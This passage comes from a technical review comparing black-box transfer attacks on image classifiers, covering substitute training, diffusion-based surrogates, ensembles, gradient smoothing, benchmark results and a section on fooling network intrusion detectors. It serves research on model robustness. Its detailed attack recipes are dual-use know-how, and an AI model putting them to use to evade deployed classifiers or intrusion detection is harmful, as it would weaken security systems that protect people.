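A substitute needs a decision boundary close to the target's around the images the attacker cares about, but it doesn't need to be accurate. In a test on road signs, adversarial examples made on a substitute with 60.1% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, those made on two substitutes with 71.4% accuracy.

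In this study, Papernot and colleagues found that FGSM and JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels at a time, transferred similarly well when the total change was equal. But they had first removed JSMA's stopping rule, which normally ends the attack as soon as the substitute makes the desired mistake. Increasing the share of altered pixels from 7% to 29% then raised the average transfer rate from 14.7% to 55.5%. Like Carlini-Wagner, JSMA thus needed extra margin to transfer well.

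A substitute can even work better than direct access. The researchers trained a network on FGSM examples at ε = 0.15 and then attacked it at ε = 0.3. Examples computed on the network itself fooled it 10.1% of the time, compared with 38.5% for examples from a substitute. Defensive distillation also stopped direct FGSM but not FGSM through a substitute. In both cases the target's own gradient had become uninformative, but the substitute's was usable. When the defender trained at ε = 0.3 instead, the substitute attack's success rate fell to 1.3%, so this advantage disappears against a network that actually resists changes of the size tested.

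The method needs only the target's labels, not its full prediction confidences, as Dong and colleagues later claimed. Their other objection, that it takes a tremendous number of queries, is fair for larger problems. Even on MNIST, *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* used 64,000 queries to get a substitute with about 96% accuracy.

### DaST and its comparison of four back-ends

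*DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020), short for data-free substitute training, removed the need for starting images. A generator network turns random noise into images, the target model labels them, and the substitute learns to reproduce those labels. The generator learns to produce images on which the two models' labels differ, because the substitute learns most from these.

Left alone, such a generator may produce images of only a few classes. Zhou and colleagues gave it a separate branch for each class and trained it to minimise

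e^(−d) + 0.2 · C

where d measures the disagreement between target and substitute, and C is the cross-entropy for the class that the branch should produce. Ideally C would use the target's prediction, but its gradient would then have to pass through the target. The method uses the substitute's prediction instead, which becomes a better stand-in as training goes on.

They tested the substitutes with AdverTorch's FGSM, BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks. The next table gives transfer rates on MNIST. "Ordinary surrogate" means a network trained on the target's own training set. The size is the average L2 norm of the untargeted perturbations in the second column.

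| Attack | DaST with probabilities | Size | DaST with labels only | Ordinary surrogate | DaST with probabilities, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.8% | 5.41 | 35.7% | 59.7% | 20.5% |
| BIM | 96.4% | 4.81 | 64.6% | 85.7% | 57.2% |
| PGD | 54.0% | 3.99 | 23.2% | 37.9% | 47.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 27.4% | 2.74 | 18.2% | 23.3% | 23.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the target was a VGG-16 network and the substitutes had three different architectures. These are untargeted rates for substitutes trained on the target's probabilities, with average sizes in brackets:

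| Attack | VGG-13 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6.9% (1.54) | 18.0% (1.54) | 39.6% (1.54) |
| BIM | 93.1% (1.18) | 31.7% (1.54) | 59.7% (1.18) |
| PGD | 56.1% (1.08) | 10.0% (1.11) | 29.1% (1.10) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 56.8% (1.64) | 11.5% (1.64) | 13.5% (0.74) |

BIM has the highest transfer rate in every column of both tables except those listing perturbation sizes, usually with a smaller perturbation than FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues found the reverse order on ImageNet. The substitute training does not seem to explain the difference, because the ordinary surrogate also favored BIM on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, where BIM transferred at 59.2% and FGSM at 39.1%. The small datasets or the settings may explain it better.

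A test on a digit classifier from a Microsoft Azure tutorial gives some support to the idea that substitutes help BIM more than FGSM. With the ordinary surrogate, FGSM had a success rate of 78.0% and BIM 66.3%. With label-only DaST, both reached about 98%. BIM should gain more than FGSM when the surrogate's loss surface gets closer to the target's, because BIM follows the surrogate's surface more closely.

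The gap between BIM and PGD is harder to explain. The two attacks differ only in their starting point, and a random start shouldn't make PGD 42 points worse on MNIST if the later steps can cross the whole perturbation box. PGD's perturbations were also about a sixth smaller, so the attacks probably ran with different budgets, step sizes or step counts. Zhou and colleagues don't state these settings, so their comparison is weak evidence about BIM and PGD as algorithms.

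Carlini-Wagner made the smallest changes on MNIST and transferred least. On CIFAR-10, its targeted examples from the ordinary surrogate succeeded more often than its untargeted ones (23.2% against 9.8%), although targeted transfer is normally far harder. The targeted changes were nearly three times as long, at 2.05 against 0.77. Transfer did not depend only on length. At the same average length of 1.64, Carlini-Wagner succeeded 56.8% of the time from VGG-13, a close relative of the target, and 11.5% from ResNet-18.

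Untargeted FGSM's 6.9% success rate from VGG-13 is the strangest figure. Targeted FGSM reached 18.3% from the same substitute, and nearly every targeted success is also an untargeted one. Stepping towards a chosen class therefore caused more errors than stepping away from the true class. BIM reached 93.1% from the same substitute, so the network's gradients became useful after the first steps. The substitute's loss may be misleading right next to the clean image, as it is in networks that mask their gradients.

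Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. For the large MNIST substitute, the main comparison gives untargeted Carlini-Wagner a rate of 27.35% and a size of 2.74, but the comparison of architectures gives 23.80% and 2.99. The second pair is identical to the targeted result in the main comparison, so someone probably copied it into the wrong place. The main comparison also gives targeted FGSM a rate of 20.45%, which appears elsewhere as the result for the medium-sized substitute, with 23.93% for the large one. The Carlini-Wagner discrepancy doesn't change the order of the untargeted attacks, but a targeted FGSM rate of 23.93% would move FGSM from last place to just ahead of Carlini-Wagner's 23.80%.

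DaST's label-only attack on the Azure model needed about 20 million queries, and the version with probabilities needed about 2 million. After that, generating adversarial examples requires no more queries. The Boundary Attack, which uses only labels and needs no surrogate, took about 670 queries per image in the same study and always succeeded. At that rate, label-only DaST saves queries only if an attacker wants to fool the model on more than about 30,000 images. Zhou and colleagues argue that DaST's queries are also harder to trace, because every one is a different image.

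### Diffusion models in place of the generator

Many of these queries are made at the start of training, when the generator still produces noise and the substitute learns very little from the target's labels. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) calls this the "cold start" problem and avoids it with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that produces realistic pictures from the first query. The method searches Stable Diffusion's internal representation for images on which the target's prediction is uncertain. With 2,000 queries, the substitute agreed with the target on 52.1% of house-number images. However, the search as written needs the target's probabilities, and the experiments assume a target that returns a single label. The uncertainty computed from a single label would always be zero.

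The substitute's accuracy may also drop later in training, as the generator moves on to new kinds of images, and an attacker without real data has no test set to detect the drop. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) trains the generator to keep features that stay useful from one round to the next, and this kept the substitute's accuracy steady throughout the attack.

Shao, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks*, were the first to use a diffusion model for data-free substitute attacks. They give PGD as an example of an attack to run on the substitute. When they prompted the diffusion model with only a class name, it produced drawings, landscapes and even text, and for some classes the target recognised fewer than 10% of the images. They therefore kept the images for which the target's predictions barely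 changed under slight noise, since this stability suggests that an image resembles the target's training data. They then used these images to guide further generation.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, object that this filtering takes too many queries. They generate 200,000 images with prompts such as "a photo of a church" and train the substitute on them, using the class names in the prompts as labels. On CIFAR-10, the substitute reached 80.6% accuracy before any queries to the target. They then query the target for labels on some of the images and fine-tune the substitute on those labels. The term "data-free" applies only loosely here, since the attacker knows the class names and uses a generator that someone else trained on an enormous collection of images.

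Their back-ends are FGSM, BIM and PGD, with ε = 8/255 and steps of 2/255, settings they took from an earlier data-free attack called TEBA. All the methods below had 150,000 queries and saw only labels:

| Method on CIFAR-10 | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaST, untargeted | 8.6% | 11.9% | 8.1% |
| TEBA, untargeted | 33.2% | 55.4% | 49.4% |
| Shi and colleagues, untargeted | 63.5% | 70.8% | 66.8% |
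| Shi and colleagues, targeted | 15.8% | 70.7% | 66.9% |

BIM leads in every row, but PGD is now close behind, as expected, since the two attacks are nearly the same. DaST scores low partly because the query limit is far below what it needed on Azure. The last two rows look doubtful because BIM and PGD do as well when they must produce one chosen class as they do when any mistake counts. With TEBA's substitute, BIM's rate falls from 55.4% to 29.8% when the class is chosen. Shi and colleagues don't explain why their method has no such gap.

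They also saved the substitute every five epochs while training it on synthetic images. Its accuracy kept rising, but the attack success rate peaked within the first five epochs and then slowly fell. Miller and Vosoughi had found the same with undertrained surrogates. The most accurate substitute may therefore not produce the most successful attacks.

### Random resizing and padding

The additions inside the loop work with any of these surrogates. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) borrows from data augmentation, which alters training images slightly each time so that a network doesn't memorise them. At each step, with probability 0.5, the attack enlarges the 299-pixel image to a random size below 330 pixels and pads it with zeros to 330. The gradient passes back through the resizing to the original pixels. Random resizing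 and padding had earlier served as a defence, because many adversarial examples stop working when the image changes size.

The next table shows transfer from Inception v3 at ε = 15, averaged over the three other ordinary networks in the study.

| Back-end | Plain | With input diversity |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 11.8% | 28.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 32.9% | 57.1% |

Adding random resizing moved BIM ahead of plain FGSM, which averaged 22.3%. Combining momentum with resizing added more than the sum of their separate gains. All four iterative attacks fooled the surrogate, Inception v3, on 99.9% of images, so success on the surrogate did not predict how well they transferred. Transforming the image at every step, instead of half the time, increased transfer further but made the attack less successful on the surrogate.

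### Attacking several surrogates at once

An example that fools several networks is more likely to rely on something they share. Liu and colleagues attacked an ensemble of surrogates in 2016 by averaging their predicted probabilities. Dong and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. If p_k is surrogate k's probability for the true class and the weights w_k add up to 1, the three versions are:

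- predictions: J = −log(w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K)
- losses: J = −(w₁ log p₁ + … + w_K log p_K)
- logits: average the logits first, then apply one softmax and cross-entropy

They found that averaging the logits worked best across attacks and models, and suggested that logits preserve more detail than probabilities do. The gradients may also help explain the result. In an example with two equally weighted surrogates with two classes each, the first still classifies the image correctly, with a margin of 4, and the second already misclassifies it, with a margin of −1. The table shows how strongly each averaging method pushes down each margin.

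| What the attack averages | Push on the first surrogate | Push on the second surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 0.009 | 0.366 |
| Predictions | 0.014 | 0.157 |
| Logits | 0.091 | 0.091 |

Averaging the losses gives the surrogate that the attack has already fooled forty times as much influence as the other, while averaging the logits gives them equal influence. However, a surrogate with unusually large logits can dominate the logit average, so the attacker may have to lower its weight.

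### Changing the backward pass

Some additions change how the surrogate computes gradients without changing its predictions. A rectified linear unit passes the gradient back where its input was positive and blocks it elsewhere. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, passes the gradient back only to that value. Wang, Tong and He (2023), in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, suspected that blocking gradients in these ways hurts transfer. Randomly blocking more of the gradient inside a ResNet-50 made FGSM, BIM and MI-FGSM transfer less well, while restoring blocked parts improved all three.

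Their method, BPA, replaces the hard on-off derivative with that of a smooth function of similar shape, and divides the gradient in each pooling window among all its values, with larger values receiving more. LinBP, an earlier method, treats every rectified linear unit as if it passed everything. SGM sends more of the gradient through a ResNet's skip connections, which carry signals past a block of layers unchanged. The following averages cover nine target networks, three of them adversarially trained, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

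| Back-end | Ordinary gradient | SGM | LinBP | BPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 17.6% | 26.3% | 29.3% | 37.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 26.9% | 34.8% | 35.8% | 47.0% |
| VMI-FGSM | 41.2% | 48.5% | 45.2% | 53.5% |

PGD with BPA transfers better than MI-FGSM with the ordinary gradient, so changing the backward pass can matter more than changing the back-end. The back-ends rank in the same order in every column, but the gap between PGD and VMI-FGSM shrinks from 24 points to 16, possibly because altered derivatives and neighbourhood sampling partly fix the same problem.

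With BPA, the attack no longer follows the true gradient of the surrogate's loss. This would be a flaw in a white-box attack, but in a transfer attack even the surrogate's exact gradient is only an estimate of the target's.

### Smoothing the gradient

The last optional line comes from Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*. They noticed that defended networks often base their predictions on different regions of an image than ordinary networks do, so a perturbation tied closely to the surrogate's regions may fail against them. They therefore looked for a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image.

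With shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction, this would require 225 gradients per step. But if the network's gradient is nearly the same for a shifted image as for the original, the attacker can compute one gradient, shift that instead, and take a weighted average. This amounts to blurring the gradient with a 15 by 15 kernel before the update. (They checked that the loss changes little under such shifts, which is weaker than showing that the gradient does.)

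Blurring the gradient matters because the update uses only the sign of each value. If three neighbouring pixels have gradients 3, −1 and 2, and the kernel's weights are ¼, ½ and ¼, blurring changes the middle value from −1 to 0.75. The middle pixel then moves in the same direction as its neighbours, which makes the perturbation visibly smoother.

The next table shows published success rates averaged over eight defences, with ε = 16. The ensemble averages the logits of Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152.

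| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception v3, smoothed | Ensemble | Ensemble, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 11.8% | 24.8% | 21.4% | 36.0% |
| MI-FGSM | 14.5% | 29.5% | 45.6% | 72.8% |
| Input diversity | 19.7% | 41.1% | 61.9% | 82.0% |

Smoothing doubles the success rates from a single surrogate. Using an ensemble triples MI-FGSM's rate but less than doubles FGSM's, so how much an addition helps depends on the back-end attack. FGSM trails MI-FGSM by less than three percentage points on one surrogate but by 37 points on the smoothed ensemble. Part of the ensemble's gain comes from including better surrogates than Inception v3, since MI-FGSM averages 25.6% from Inception-ResNet v2 alone. The ensemble also needs four gradients per step.

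Dong and colleagues left out BIM and Carlini-Wagner because earlier work had found that they transfer poorly. That is understandable, but an attack that transfers poorly on its own may transfer better with additions such as input diversity, which more than doubled BIM's transfer rate.

### Starting a query attack from a surrogate

An attacker who can query the target while making each example doesn't have to rely on transfer alone. A score-based attack estimates the target's gradient by moving the image slightly in random directions u and comparing the scores f:

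estimated gradient = average of u · (f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ

where μ is a small distance. Every direction takes a query, and in an image with hundreds of thousands of values, most random directions reveal very little. A surrogate can reduce this cost by providing a better starting point.

In the toy example, BIM on the kinked surrogate failed to fool the target, but it reduced the target's margin from 1.3 to 0.16. Lowering the second feature by another 0.1 then fools the target, and a search that tries one feature at a time would find this change in a few queries. Starting from the original input, the search would have to find the right direction for all three features, because no change to one or two of them within the budget of 0.3 fools the target.

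Decision-based attacks can use a surrogate to find a starting point. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the target already misclassifies and uses queries to bring it closer to the original. That first image can be a transferred example with a large perturbation. A large budget or a high κ does little harm here, because the queries then shrink the perturbation.

The surrogate can also guide the search itself. Among the score-based attacks that Mahmood and Rathbun survey, P-RGF (prior-guided random gradient-free) biases its search toward directions close to the surrogate's gradient, and TREMBA searches a compact space of perturbations learned on a surrogate. P-RGF takes only a gradient from the surrogate, corrects it at every step using the target's outputs, and has no separate back-end attack that could overfit.

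## Laboratory comparisons of the five attacks

Any addition to a black-box pipeline can change the transfer rate, so a fair comparison of back-end attacks must use the same surrogate, images, targets and budget. The largest recent test of this kind, the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, covers FGSM, BIM and MI-FGSM but not PGD or Carlini-Wagner. Evidence on those two has to come from smaller studies with other settings.

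### Three attacks on thirteen models

Wang and colleagues ran the attacks on a ResNet-50 surrogate with 1,000 ImageNet-style images and a budget of 16/255, using 10 steps for BIM and MI-FGSM. They tested the resulting images on the surrogate itself, seven other ordinary networks and five defences. Two of the defences are an adversarially trained network and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The other three, HGD, NRP and DiffPure, try to clean the image before it reaches a classifier. DiffPure does this by adding noise and regenerating the image with a diffusion model.

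In the table, ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin are vision transformers. MEF, the revised version of NCS, had the highest average among the gradient-based attacks.

| Target | FGSM | BIM | MI-FGSM | MEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 49.2% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% | 57.9% | 95.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 48.2% | 33.6% | 53.4% | 94.1% |
| Inception v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% | 37.4% | 91.4% |
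| ViT | 11.9% | 7.5% | 14.5% | 68.4% |
| PiT | 14.1% | 11.7% | 22.5% | 80.8% |
| Visformer | 18.7% | 14.4% | 26.2% | 88.7% |
| Swin | 19.4% | 15.7% | 28.1% | 88.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 40.0% | 39.7% | 40.6% | 47.6% |
| HGD | 8.8% | 5.9% | 17.9% | 86.7% |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.8% | 26.2% | 27.4% | 41.2% |
| NRP | 53.1% | 42.3% | 58.5% | 81.6% |
| DiffPure | 15.8% | 8.7% | 13.3% | 44.3% |
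| Published average | 30.3% | 27.7% | 38.3% | 77.5% |
| Average without the surrogate | 28.7% | 21.7% | 33.1% | 75.7% |

FGSM beats BIM on all 12 models other than the surrogate. The published averages make the gap look small because they include the surrogate, where BIM is 50 points ahead. MI-FGSM beats BIM everywhere, and it beats FGSM everywhere except on DiffPure.

MI-FGSM has a modest lead over FGSM. Its success rate averages 49.6% on the three convolutional targets, compared with 45.2% for FGSM, and 22.8% on the four transformers, compared with 16.0%. The success rates of all three older attacks fall by more than half when the target is a transformer, while MEF's falls by only about 12 points.

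FGSM's 2.5-point lead on DiffPure is small, at 25 images, but it is consistent with the results on printed photographs, where FGSM's coarse changes also survived better than BIM's finer ones. Blurring the gradient before each MI-FGSM step raises its rate on DiffPure from 13.3% to 32.3% but lowers its rate on Swin from 28.1% to 19.0%. An attacker who expects a cleaning step might therefore choose a different attack from one who expects an ordinary transformer.

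NRP seems to provide almost no defense here, since BIM fools it more often than it fools any undefended target. Wang and colleagues don't say which classifier receives the cleaned images. If it is related to ResNet-50, that would explain some of the high rates.

### What the successors add, and at what cost

MEF's average is twice MI-FGSM's, but MEF also computes far more gradients. The benchmark equalises the number of steps without accounting for how many gradients each step requires. At NCS's rate of 20 gradients per step, ten steps require 200 gradient computations, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM and one for FGSM.

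The number of gradients an attack computes explains only part of the difference in results. VMI-FGSM needs about 210 gradients at its usual settings and averages 52.7%, while PGN needs about 400 and averages 70.6%. Some later attacks do worse than older ones. AdaMSI-FGM, published in 2024, averages 39.9%, well below VMI-FGSM from 2021, and AI-FGTM averages 36.3%, below plain MI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons in the original papers, which often left out the relevant baselines.

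An attacker can also use extra computation to add surrogates. Wang and colleagues ran a basic ensemble attack on ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and Inception v3, with MI-FGSM as the default back-end. On the nine models that weren't surrogates, the average rose from 27.7% with one surrogate to 52.2% with four. On the transformers alone, the ensemble averaged 54.4%, compared with 46.7% for VMI-FGSM on a single surrogate. The ensemble needs about 40 gradients, a fifth of VMI-FGSM's total, but the attacker has to have four networks.

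Altering the input helps even more. OPS, which applies random transformations and perturbations while computing the gradient, averages 91.2% from one ResNet-50. The differences among FGSM, BIM and MI-FGSM are small compared with these gains, so the choice of back-end may be one of the less important decisions in a modern transfer attack.

### Mistakes that the attack didn't cause

The three older attacks are within a point of each other on the adversarially trained network, and within 1.2 points on the smoothed one. The benchmark's count includes images that the target would have misclassified anyway, so the 40% figure on the adversarially trained network is not each attack's success rate.

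Wang and colleagues don't report these targets' error on clean images, but it can't be much higher than the lowest success rate of any attack, because an attack seldom turns a misclassified image into a correctly classified one. Across roughly a hundred untargeted attacks, the lowest success rate is 38.4% on the adversarially trained network and 26.2% on the smoothed one.

The clean error is probably close to those limits. VMI-FGSM more than triples BIM's success rate on Swin, but on the adversarially trained network it reaches 41.9% against BIM's 39.7%. If the attacks caused most of these errors, that gap should be larger. The targeted results also support this, because ordinary mistakes rarely land on the chosen class and nearly every targeted method scores below 0.5% on both defences. However, targeted transfer is hard in any case.

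Suppose the clean error is c and the attack fools a share a of the images that the target would otherwise classify correctly. If the original mistakes remain mistakes, the reported rate is

c + (1 − c) · a

If the adversarially trained network has a clean error c of 38.4%, a is 2.6% for FGSM, 2.1% for BIM, 3.6% for MI-FGSM and 14.9% for MEF. MEF would then be about four times as effective as MI-FGSM, although their reported rates of 47.6% and 40.6% are fairly similar. The ratio depends on the assumed c and would be smaller if the clean error were lower.

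The plain back-end attacks have very little effect on these defences when run from an ordinary ResNet-50, but transfer attacks can succeed against them at this budget. DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate before attacking it, reaches error rates of 70.8% on the adversarially trained network and 85.7% on the smoothed one.

### Defended targets at a smaller budget

Djilani and colleagues avoid the clean-error problem by counting a success only when the attack changes the target's prediction. They use a budget of 4/255, a quarter of what is usual in transfer work. The next table compares attacks transferred from an ordinary surrogate against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, which is run with full access to each target. LGV is a transfer attack that collects several surrogates by continuing to train one network.

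| Adversarially trained target | MI-FGSM | TI-FGSM | LGV | AutoAttack, full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 2.9% | 43.8% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 2.6% | 42.9% |
| Swin-B | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 27.1% |
| Swin-L | 0.6% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 26.0% |

At the same budget, MI-FGSM changes more than 40% of an undefended ResNet-50's predictions but fewer than 2% of the adversarially trained version's. AutoAttack shows that the defended network has many adversarial examples within the budget, but an attacker using an ordinary surrogate doesn't find them.

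(MI-FGSM scored 10.5% on this ResNet-50 in the experiment on step counts. That experiment probably used a larger budget, since LGV reached 99.7% on the undefended target there and 90.1% at 4/255.)

Larger networks weren't consistently harder to fool with transfer attacks, although AutoAttack usually had less success against them. A defence that combines a robust network with an ordinary one ranked second against AutoAttack, but MI-FGSM and several other transfer attacks were more successful against it than against older adversarially trained networks. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network makes the defence vulnerable to attacks made on ordinary surrogates.

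### Undefended surrogates understate the threat

Most benchmarks run every attack on ordinary surrogates, even when the target is defended. In November 2025, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum reported a much larger test of this practice, with nine attacks and 181 models, in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026). They used budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Without any attack, the average error was 12.3% for defended CIFAR-10 models and 28.3% for defended ImageNet models.

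None of the five appears in its original form among the nine attacks. The closest are VNI-FGSM, which adds Nesterov look-ahead and variance tuning to MI-FGSM, and AutoAttack, whose main component is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. Here AutoAttack ran on a surrogate, like any other transfer attack. The figures below are the percentage points of error that the attack added. "Defended surrogate" means the moderately robust one.

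| Dataset and attack | Ordinary target, ordinary surrogate | Ordinary target, defended surrogate | Defended target, ordinary surrogate | Defended target, defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VNI-FGSM | 79.6 | 23.8 | 3.4 | 17.2 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 90.6 | 10.6 | 1.6 | 12.8 |
| ImageNet, VNI-FGSM | 33.9 | 10.6 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| ImageNet, AutoAttack | 27.0 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 4.8 |

Both attacks do best against a defended target when the surrogate is defended too. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack from an ordinary surrogate added 4.6 points of error to defended models, and the strongest from a defended surrogate added 17.2. Fenaux and colleagues' headline figure is that ordinary surrogates underestimate the added error by a factor of 3.73 on CIFAR-10, and their factor for ImageNet is 2.15. Total error on the CIFAR-10 targets rose by a smaller factor, from 16.9% with an ordinary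 surrogate to 29.5% with a defended one, because much of it comes from mistakes the models make on unattacked images.

The choice of defended surrogate seems to matter less. Fenaux and colleagues tested ten CIFAR-10 surrogates, with defences ranging from the weakest to the strongest, and found no clear relation between a surrogate's robustness and its usefulness for attacking other defended models.

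Gradient alignment is a plausible explanation for the overall pattern. Djilani and colleagues measured it on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that robust targets' gradients were more similar to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even across very different architectures. Fenaux and colleagues also cite some evidence for BIM, from an earlier test by Na and others on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which it transferred better between adversarially trained networks.

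The results against defended models in Wang and colleagues' benchmark therefore probably understate what a well-prepared attacker could do with FGSM, BIM or MI-FGSM, though it is unknown by how much at a perturbation limit of 16/255.

Fenaux and colleagues also treat the choice of model as a game in which attacker and defender each decide whether to use a defended model. If the attacker can choose among the nine attacks as well, announcing the defence lowers an ImageNet defender's accuracy by only 0.18 points and does not lower a CIFAR-10 defender's. The defender should nearly always use a defended model, so an attacker can guess that choice without being told.

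### Carlini-Wagner under the same pixel limit

Carlini-Wagner is hard to place in these tables because it has no fixed budget. Petrov and Hospedales (2019) found a way around this in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They objected that earlier comparisons, such as a 2018 study of 18 image classifiers by Su and others, usually tested each attack at one or a few settings chosen to keep the change invisible.

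The experiment used strong settings for FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner, regardless of how visible the changes were. FGSM had a budget of 100 brightness levels, BIM took 100 steps of one level, and Carlini-Wagner used κ = 50 and an unusually high learning rate. Every result was then clipped to the same limit per pixel, rounded to whole brightness levels and tested on seven classifiers from the VGG and Inception families, two of them ensembles. The five individual networks had classified all the original images correctly with at least 98% confidence, so errors on clean images did not affect the results.

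The next table gives the average success rates from the best surrogate for each attack, again including the surrogate itself.

| Largest change per pixel | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 48% | 48% |
| 20 | 63% | 70% | 62% |
| 30 | 71% | 81% | 71% |
| 50 | 83% | 88% | 81% |
| 70 | 90% | 89% | 88% |

BIM performs best in the middle of the range, and Carlini-Wagner does about as well as FGSM. Both results look odd next to the 2026 benchmark. One reason is that the results are averaged over seven classifiers, three of which are VGG-16, VGG-19 and the ensemble of the two. That ensemble was also FGSM's best surrogate, so a good part of FGSM's average is close to white-box success.

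Clipping also changes BIM and Carlini-Wagner, but not FGSM, since FGSM at 100 levels, clipped to 20, is identical to FGSM at 20. BIM's pixels have had 100 steps to drift, so clipping leaves many more of them at the edge of the budget than ten steps of ε/10 would. This partly offsets BIM's usual disadvantage of a smaller perturbation. Carlini-Wagner changes even more, because it was designed to find small perturbations and here it makes a deliberately large one that is then clipped. The comparison shows that Carlini-Wagner's logit objective can produce transferable changes when large ones are allowed, but it provides little evidence about the attack at κ = 0, which transfers poorly.

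### Where PGD fits among the image results

Neither comparison includes PGD. The closest evidence comes from Wang, Tong and He's experiments on altered backward passes, where PGD scored about nine points lower than MI-FGSM when both used the ordinary gradient. The gap between BIM and MI-FGSM in the 2026 benchmark is roughly the same, as expected if PGD and BIM are nearly the same attack. The targets differ, so the comparison is only approximate.

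Another hint comes from comparing AutoAttack, which includes PGD among other attacks, with VNI-FGSM, which uses momentum. With the same defended surrogate, VNI-FGSM did better on both datasets and against both kinds of target. AutoAttack did better from ordinary surrogates on CIFAR-10, by 90.6 points to 79.6, but the two attacks may not have used the same surrogates there, because Fenaux and colleagues used the models specified in each attack's original paper where they could.

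### Network intrusion detection

The attacks can rank quite differently outside image classification. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, September 2026) tested eight attacks on systems that label network traffic as normal or malicious, using about 6.3 million traffic records covering 20 kinds of malicious activity. The surrogate was a small feed-forward network, and the targets were 14 other models, most of them built from decision trees.

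Decision trees have no useful gradients, so an attacker can't run PGD or FGSM on them directly. The attacker uses the gradients of a neural surrogate instead. The attack succeeds when the target labels a modified malicious record as normal.

PGD, FGSM and DeepFool transferred best, with median success rates between 82% and 88%. The L2 version of Carlini-Wagner averaged 47%, with large differences between targets, and its L-infinity version had one of the two lowest medians. PGD and FGSM had similar medians, so overfitting from PGD's many steps did not obviously reduce its transfer here.

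The models missed an average of 13% of unmodified malicious records, so some of the attacks' success is again ordinary error. The paper gives two average success rates against undefended models, 41% and 56%, and the second fits its other figures better. If the models catch 87% of about 231,000 ordinary malicious records, and 67% of the combined set when 205,000 adversarial records are added, they must miss about 56% of the adversarial records.

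It is hard to say whether PGD is a better transfer attack than Carlini-Wagner on this data, because Alatawi used one common configuration of a standard attack library but doesn't state the budgets, step counts or κ. If Carlini-Wagner ran with κ = 0, it was at a disadvantage. The attacks also changed the normalised features of each record, such as counts and durations, and a real connection might not be able to produce the altered values.

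Voting didn't help, as ensembles of the models that did best on clean data were fooled by 98% of PGD examples and 95% of FGSM examples. Training on adversarial records cut these rates to 5% and 3%, but the L-infinity Carlini-Wagner attack still succeeded 39% of the time. The defended models were trained on examples from the same eight attacks, so the low rates for PGD and FGSM may not hold for new attacks or other settings. A separate classifier recognised FGSM and PGD examples almost perfectly and Carlini-Wagner examples slightly less well, so the attacks that transferred best were also among the easiest to identify.

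### What distorts a comparison

Budgets are the most obvious problem in comparing attacks. Petrov and Hospedales followed several attacks on one sample image and found that their mean squared changes differed by orders of magnitude, so no single threshold suits them all. Norms cause confusion even in careful work. Djilani and colleagues list FGSM's original budget of 0.25 as an L2 norm in a table of earlier test settings, although it was an L-infinity limit. Changing every pixel of a 28-by-28 MNIST digit by 0.25 gives an L2 norm of 7, not 0.25.

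Perturbations with the same L-infinity budget can differ in visibility, because changing one pixel by 100 levels gives the same L-infinity norm as changing every pixel by 100 levels. Petrov and Hospedales therefore also plotted their results against SSIM, a similarity score that follows human judgement more closely. Their conclusions held under SSIM too, probably because all three attacks spread their changes over the whole image.

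A weak baseline can make any new attack look good. In *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use BIM as the baseline and treat a higher transfer rate as a sign of a better attack. But BIM has the lowest average transfer rate of all the gradient-based attacks in the 2026 benchmark, and FGSM would pass this test with a tenth of the computation. A new method should at least beat MI-FGSM, and one that computes 20 gradients per step should also beat other methods that do the same.

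Step counts matter too, since the conventional ten steps favour attacks that peak early.

Many studies test adversarial images as floating-point arrays and never save them as files, which skips the rounding to whole brightness levels. Rounding barely affects FGSM, which changes almost every value by the full 16 levels, but Carlini-Wagner is much more sensitive to it. If Carlini-Wagner's average L2 change of 0.32 on Inception v3 were spread evenly over the image, each value would change by about 0.16 of a brightness level, and rounding would erase the change.

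Wang and colleagues recommend saving images as PNG or JPG before testing them. PNG keeps every pixel value exactly, but JPEG compression made many of the iterative adversarial examples ineffective in Kurakin and colleagues' tests.

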